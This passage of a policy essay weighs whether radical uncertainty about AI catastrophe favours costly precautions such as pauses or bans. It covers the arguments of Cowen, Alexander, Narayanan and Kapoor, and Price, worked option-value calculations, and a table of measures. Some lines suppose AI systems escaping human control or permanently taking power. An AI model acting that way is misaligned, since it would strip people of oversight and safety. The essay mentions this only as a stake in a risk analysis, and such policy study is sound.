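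An average is much less sensitive than maximin to a remote possibility. If a forecaster's average probability is 2% and they give a 1% weight to the possibility that it is 8%, the average rises only to 2.06%. Under maximin, the same possibility counts as much as if it were certain. Each side in a dispute can therefore win by naming a slightly worse case, unless the other side can show that it does not belong in the range.

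Manski replies that the range is subjective but should not be arbitrary, because it should follow from credible assumptions and the available data. Weak assumptions give a wide range that many people can accept. Stronger assumptions give a more precise answer, but it loses its support if one of them is wrong. Manski calls the unsupported precision common in policy analysis "incredible certitude". The reply works well for a medical treatment, where patient data can rule out part of the range. It helps less with AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases that could rule out 8% but not 5%.

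Robust satisficing is less sensitive to the ends of the range, because a few extreme scenarios need not disqualify an option that does well in most others. But it raises the question of how much each scenario should count. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss the concern that a measure of robustness is really a probability measure, which the method was meant to avoid, and think the concern may be answerable. They also suggest a defence based on voting, in which each scenario is like a voter who approves every option that is good enough, and robust satisficing chooses the option with the most approval. Even so, someone has to decide which scenarios to include, and splitting one scenario into three would triple its influence unless the scenarios are weighted.

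Info-gap theory faces the same concern. Ben-Haim notes that the more robust option is sometimes also the one more likely to meet the standard, which sounds like "a free lunch" because the calculation uses no probabilities. This happens, for example, when the options' errors follow the same distribution once each is divided by its error scale. Choosing the scales then partly replaces choosing probabilities. A forecaster who could be wrong about the risk of AI by a factor of ten or a thousand has little basis for choosing a scale.

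Even a very wide range covers only the possibilities someone has thought of. Manski points out that decision theory assumes a complete list of the possible states of the world and does not address unlisted ones. A forecaster can allow for an overlooked route to catastrophe by raising the highest probability from 5% to 8%, and for an overlooked harm from precaution by raising the highest estimate of that harm. However, the size of each allowance is a guess, and either allowance can reverse the decision.

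## Whether radical uncertainty favours or opposes costly AI precaution

*Radical uncertainty* is a state in which nobody can justify a probability, or even a complete list of outcomes. In this state, a government cannot say how likely AI catastrophe is, or how much harm regulation might do. It may conclude that nobody knows enough to justify a costly precaution such as a long pause in AI development, but it could just as well conclude that nobody knows enough to justify building the systems.

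### Cowen's case for going ahead

Tyler Cowen made the best-known case against stopping in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). It has four steps:

1. Nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology. The printing press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also helped bring about religious wars and spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody expected any of this at the start.
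2. Destruction is easier to describe than adaptation. A story in which everyone dies is short, while a story in which society adjusts has to explain how many changes fit together. People who reason about AI from a blank slate therefore grow more pessimistic the longer they continue.
3. The right response is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction.
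4. Stopping AI would not preserve the present. Most living Americans have known only physical safety and slow technological change, and Cowen expects that stability to end anyway. The real choice is between upheaval with AI's benefits and upheaval without them.

Cowen concluded that we should "take the plunge". He expected benefits including help against other existential risks and a longer period of American dominance. He saw no prospect of international cooperation, so he thought waiting would only let China shape the technology. He did not oppose safety research, and had funded some of it.

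If nobody can foresee AI's effects, as Cowen argues in his first step, his prediction that the good will considerably outweigh the bad is no better supported than a forecast of doom. His historical examples also come from technologies whose damage left survivors who could recover.

### What survives Alexander's reply

In the reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He says people once reasoned this way about when advanced AI would arrive, although having no idea when something will happen doesn't rule out its happening soon.

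Alexander tries three reconstructions of Cowen's argument. Two use reference classes and scenario counting, which can produce almost any number. The third treats an unproven danger as having no chance of being real. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence against it either, and the virus did spread. A lack of evidence is reassuring only if someone has looked where evidence would probably appear.

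*Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* also objects that ignorance of a technology's long-term effects does not refute technical arguments about its immediate ones. An engineer can warn that a reactor design might melt down without predicting how nuclear power will change society. The comparison is fair, but engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands how AI systems might escape control.

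These replies do not refute Cowen's fourth step. The world after a pause would have dangers of its own, and the case for pausing has to account for them. Suppose that without advanced AI, pandemics and wars have a 3% chance of destroying civilization this century. If AI cut that to 1% but added a separate 2% danger, the total would still be about 3%, and stopping AI would give up its benefits without making anyone safer. If AI added a 5% danger instead, the total would be about 6%, and stopping would halve it. A government that is agnostic about AI risk cannot know which case it is in, so this version of the argument shows that the risks with and without AI need to be compared, but it does not justify proceeding.

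Cowen has more recently challenged people worried about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026) answers in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that these people mostly give optimistic investment advice, because they expect AI to become enormously powerful. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and expects shares to triple otherwise should still buy shares, since no investment pays out after extinction. Calm markets are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

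### Are disasters too easy to imagine?

Cowen's second step is a claim about bias, and the effect of such a bias can be calculated. Suppose catastrophe seems 1% likely before anyone hears an argument for it, and a persuasive argument would turn up 90% of the time if the danger were real. If one would also turn up 60% of the time without any danger, hearing it raises the probability only to 1.5%. If that figure were just 9%, the probability would rise to about 9%. The bias therefore pulls the estimate back toward its value before the argument, not to zero.

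This bias is likely to affect worry about AI. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* points out that climate researchers have reasonably valid models and precise concepts such as temperature, while the case for danger from misaligned AI relies on abstract arguments, ambiguous concepts and rough analogies. A danger that is hard to analyse is also hard to rule out, so people can keep worrying about it whether or not it is real.

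*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) lists earlier predictions that failed. After the First World War, a British prime minister was among many who said the next war would wipe out European civilization. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that the world was moving inevitably toward nuclear war. Such failures count heavily against people who are certain of disaster, but much less against someone who gives it a 10% chance. If ten unrelated dangers each had a 10% chance, there would be a 35% chance that none of them happened. Some of the warnings may also have led people to take precautions that worked.

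There is also evidence of a bias in the other direction. *Crying wolf* (2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, in which people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they feared blame if nothing happened. The effect also appeared among AI researchers, and it was stronger when the risk was speculative or nobody else was warning about it. Others now warn about AI, so that last condition no longer applies. Nobody has measured how large either bias is for AI, so together they justify less confidence in the estimates but don't show that the estimates are too high.

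### Reasons a government can give the public

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting AI development, on grounds of legitimacy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that extinction forecasts are such beliefs because they have no comparable past cases, tested theory or relevant track record behind them. They do not claim that uncertainty makes AI safe.

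Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the more a policy burdens people, the better the explanation it needs, especially if it burdens some people more than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The companies and users who benefit from those models would have to give them up because of a speculative future danger. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to using extinction forecasts in research or private decisions. They also think forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects can guide lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption.

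They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They add that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can forecast the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader accepted their test but thought a policy should also do well if the risk is high. A modest programme of safety inspections, for example, might pass their test because it is worth having at a risk of 0.01%, but fail the reader's because it would leave a risk of 10% almost untouched.

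The principle of public justification can also support precaution. A company that builds a system which might kill everyone exposes people to danger because it believes the system is safe, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their principle limits the state, and that taking a risk is different from coercing someone. But governments already stop people from endangering others, for example by licensing nuclear reactors. The disagreement is about how much evidence of danger governments need before they intervene.

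### Resilience as the alternative to restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, and not as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. Governments should therefore reduce uncertainty and build *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of measure:

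- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical and policy skills that effective defences require;
- taking steps that help whatever course AI follows;
- taking steps that assume AI remains under human control.

The last kind does not meet their own standard, because its value depends on the point in dispute. The other three could help under most estimates of the risk.

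Resilience may not be ready in time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answer a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects have so far been normal but thinks its cyber and biological risks justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies can release. They describe the drawbacks of such measures and ask why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a problem for their proposal, which depends on someone funding the defences. One reader of AI as Normal Technology supported them with an example from cybersecurity, where paying people to report flaws worked better than trying to lock down every weakness. Another thought that temporary limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities might still be necessary quite soon, because society could struggle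 to adapt fast enough.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, he says there is work to do on catastrophic risks "but we're on track", and he expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress in recent years, so a government relying on that timeline should consider what it would do with much less time.

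RAND argues that resilience matters more as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily between systems, and that it still protects a country's competitive position in favourable futures. Resilience is therefore attractive when nobody knows which future is coming. But people can recover only if they survive and remain in control. Backup power and vaccine factories would help after many AI accidents, but might be useless against a system that had permanently taken power.

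### Price's low bar for taking a warning seriously

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison between emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks AI warnings should be treated like possible heart attacks, because wrongly dismissing one could kill eight billion people. He therefore sets a very high standard of proof for anyone who wants to dismiss the concern.

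Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned in 1986 that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them after pressure from NASA, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Even the sceptics' median of 0.12% in the 2023 study is 12,000 times higher, though it covers the rest of the century rather than a single flight.

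Price answers the objection that AI forecasts lack solid data by pointing out that the shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either. A decision that cannot wait has to rely on rough expert judgments, since doing nothing is also a choice. However, the engineers had designed the part that failed and could say how it would fail, and the remedy was to wait for warmer weather. AI experts disagree about the danger, and a remedy could take years. The *Challenger* case therefore supports investigating a warning more strongly than it supports any particular response.

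That difference can be put in numbers. A measure is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe exceeds

cost ÷ (loss from catastrophe × share of the risk removed).

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. An investigation that costs 0.01 units and removes 1% of the risk is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A ban that costs 100 units and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20%. The size of the potential loss lowers both thresholds, but the ban's is still 200 times higher.

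*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* stays on the safer side of this line, arguing that urgent investigation and investment in precaution are justified by a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive. A reader objected that companies, governments and universities already take the risk seriously. That does not make the risk smaller, but it does affect how much good further spending would do, which also belongs in the formula.

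Price and the critics of restriction put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to limit freedom, as a court puts it on the prosecution. The two positions conflict less if the burden depends on the measure being proposed. A government can fund tests of a technology on the kind of evidence that would justify tests in an emergency room, and still require evidence closer to a court's standard before banning it.

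Critics also question the motives of people who warn about AI. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk now back calls to slow AI down. It suggests that their reasons may be self-serving, but that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. Price advises ignoring attacks on the messenger unless they affect the credibility of the message. Here they affect it somewhat, because a slowdown could protect leading companies from competitors. That is a reason to examine the terms of a proposed slowdown, but it is weak evidence about the danger.

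### Irreversible mistakes and the value of waiting

A government that delays a safe technology can usually allow it later, but nobody can reverse extinction. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

Suppose an AI system would bring benefits worth 50 units if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is not, and there is a 2% chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it now has an expected value of

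0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 29.

Release therefore looks better than a permanent ban, which is worth zero. Now suppose a one-year delay would reduce the benefits to 49, and tests during that year would reveal any danger. The developer would release the system only if it was safe, for an expected value of 0.98 × 49, or about 48. Waiting is worth about 19 units more than immediate release, even though immediate release also has a positive expected value.

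Almost all of that gain depends on learning, so irreversibility by itself does not justify waiting. If the tests had a chance *q* of revealing a real danger, the delay would be worth about 28 + 20*q*, which exceeds 29 only if *q* is above about 5%. If less careful developers also used the year to catch up, and this raised the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 2.1%, the threshold for *q* would rise to almost 10%.

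Irving (2026) argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the answers will not come until it is too late. If so, *q* is small and a short pause would achieve little. People who share his estimate of the danger, about 50%, may still favour a long halt, but their reason would be the size of the risk rather than the value of waiting for evidence.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. People may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, and a country that gives up its lead may never regain it. Such losses are smaller than extinction but may be much more likely.

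A company that pauses while its rivals continue also does not preserve the option of avoiding dangerous AI, because it does not control what they build. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that leading companies need an advantage over their competitors to take safety measures, such as extra monitoring and delays, without falling behind. He argues that if they paused alone, the others would catch up and everyone would take greater risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. He notes that Alexander also opposes having companies stop unilaterally, so someone can reject Cowen's argument without supporting every form of precaution. Decker's argument assumes that the leaders would use their advantage for safety, and it does not apply to a pause that all the main developers observe.

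Several strategists at RAND appeal to the value of keeping options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a "Freedom of Action" strategy, under which the United States would spend money now to preserve its choices because so much about advanced AI is unknown. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to avoid disaster and maximize long-term options without restricting the pace of progress. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, goes further and argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible, and that national advantage should be weighed only within that limit. But both a race and a badly designed halt may carry some irreversible risk, so a limit of zero would rule out every strategy.

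### Which measures hold up when the risk is unknown

A measure copes well with uncertainty if it costs little when the danger is negligible and helps substantially when the danger is large.

| Measure | If the danger is negligible | If the danger is large | What its value depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and incident monitoring | Small cost, better products | Gives warning but stops nothing by itself | Whether anyone acts on the results |
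| Safety research | Moderate cost, more reliable systems | May remove part of the danger | Whether results arrive in time |
| Defences against cyberattacks and pandemics | Useful against other threats | Block some routes to catastrophe | Whether governments pay for them |
| Preparation for a halt | Some wasted money | Makes a later halt faster and more effective | Whether a warning comes first |
| Limits on releasing certain models | Lost products and research | Slow the spread of dangerous abilities | Whether rivals release similar models |
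| Long pause by all main developers | Large loss of benefits | Buys time | Compliance, and how people use the time |
| Long pause by one developer or country | Lost lead | May pass the lead to less careful rivals | How rivals respond |
| Permanent ban | Largest loss | Removes most of the danger if it holds | Indefinite worldwide compliance |

Monitoring, research and defences do reasonably well whether the risk from AI is large or small, and all three sides of the dispute can support much of this work. Cowen favours alignment research, Narayanan and Kapoor want better evidence and stronger defences, and Price wants people to take the warnings seriously. The psychologist Steven Pinker also seems to leave room for it. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he accepts that AI's dangers are real but suggests that "doomerism" may be counterproductive.

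Preparation for a halt is less familiar. The strategy that Clark describes includes tracking who has large amounts of computing power, developing technology to verify international agreements, and writing emergency plans. To see what this might be worth, take the 2% danger and the loss of 1,000 units again. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a clear warning in time, and preparation raises the chance that a halt then works from 20% to 60%. Its value is

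0.02 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 2 units.

Preparation is worthwhile if it costs less than that, but it has no value if no warning ever comes. It also has side effects, since a government that can watch and shut down large computing centres could misuse that power. One reader of the essay on extraordinary intervention named creeping authoritarianism as a real concern.

The case for long pauses and bans depends much more on the disputed probability. With the same loss, a pause that costs 30 units and removes a fifth of the risk is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is above 15%. If the pause also raised the risk from other dangers by half a percentage point, the threshold would be 17.5%. Such a pause is therefore worthwhile at Irving's estimate of 50% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Deep uncertainty about the probability does not show which estimate is right.

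The reader who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that starting with the less burdensome measures is not enough if the danger is large. A government can reduce that problem by deciding in advance which findings would trigger a restriction, how long it would last and what would end it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's wish for policymaking that responds faster to evidence, but it fails if the danger arrives without any of those findings appearing first.

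### What each side has to show

A high probability of catastrophe does not show that a given policy would lower it. A low probability may also depend on precautions, as another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers illustrated with asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid on a collision course, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but someone would still need to prepare to deflect one. For asteroids, analysts can calculate the risk without human action and then see how much deflection would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that people will buy. A 2% forecast of AI catastrophe may therefore already assume years of safety work.

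Probabilities can be useful for AI policy, since forecasters can estimate the risk under two described futures, one with the policy and one without it. Evidence that AI is dangerous is not enough to make that comparison. Advocates of a pause also need to say which developers would comply, what researchers would accomplish in the extra time, and how much the delay would harm people who would have benefited from AI.

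Opponents also have claims to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that restrictions probably increase the risk, not merely that they could. Anyone who relies on resilience has to explain how the defences would be ready before the systems they are meant to withstand. Cowen's belief that international cooperation is impossible is a political forecast, and a failed attempt at an agreement would do far less harm than a failed ban.

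Decker also argues that AI has no realistic way to kill everyone for at least the next three years. If that is right, a pause today would give up benefits for little immediate protection, but governments would also have three years to develop ways to enforce one.
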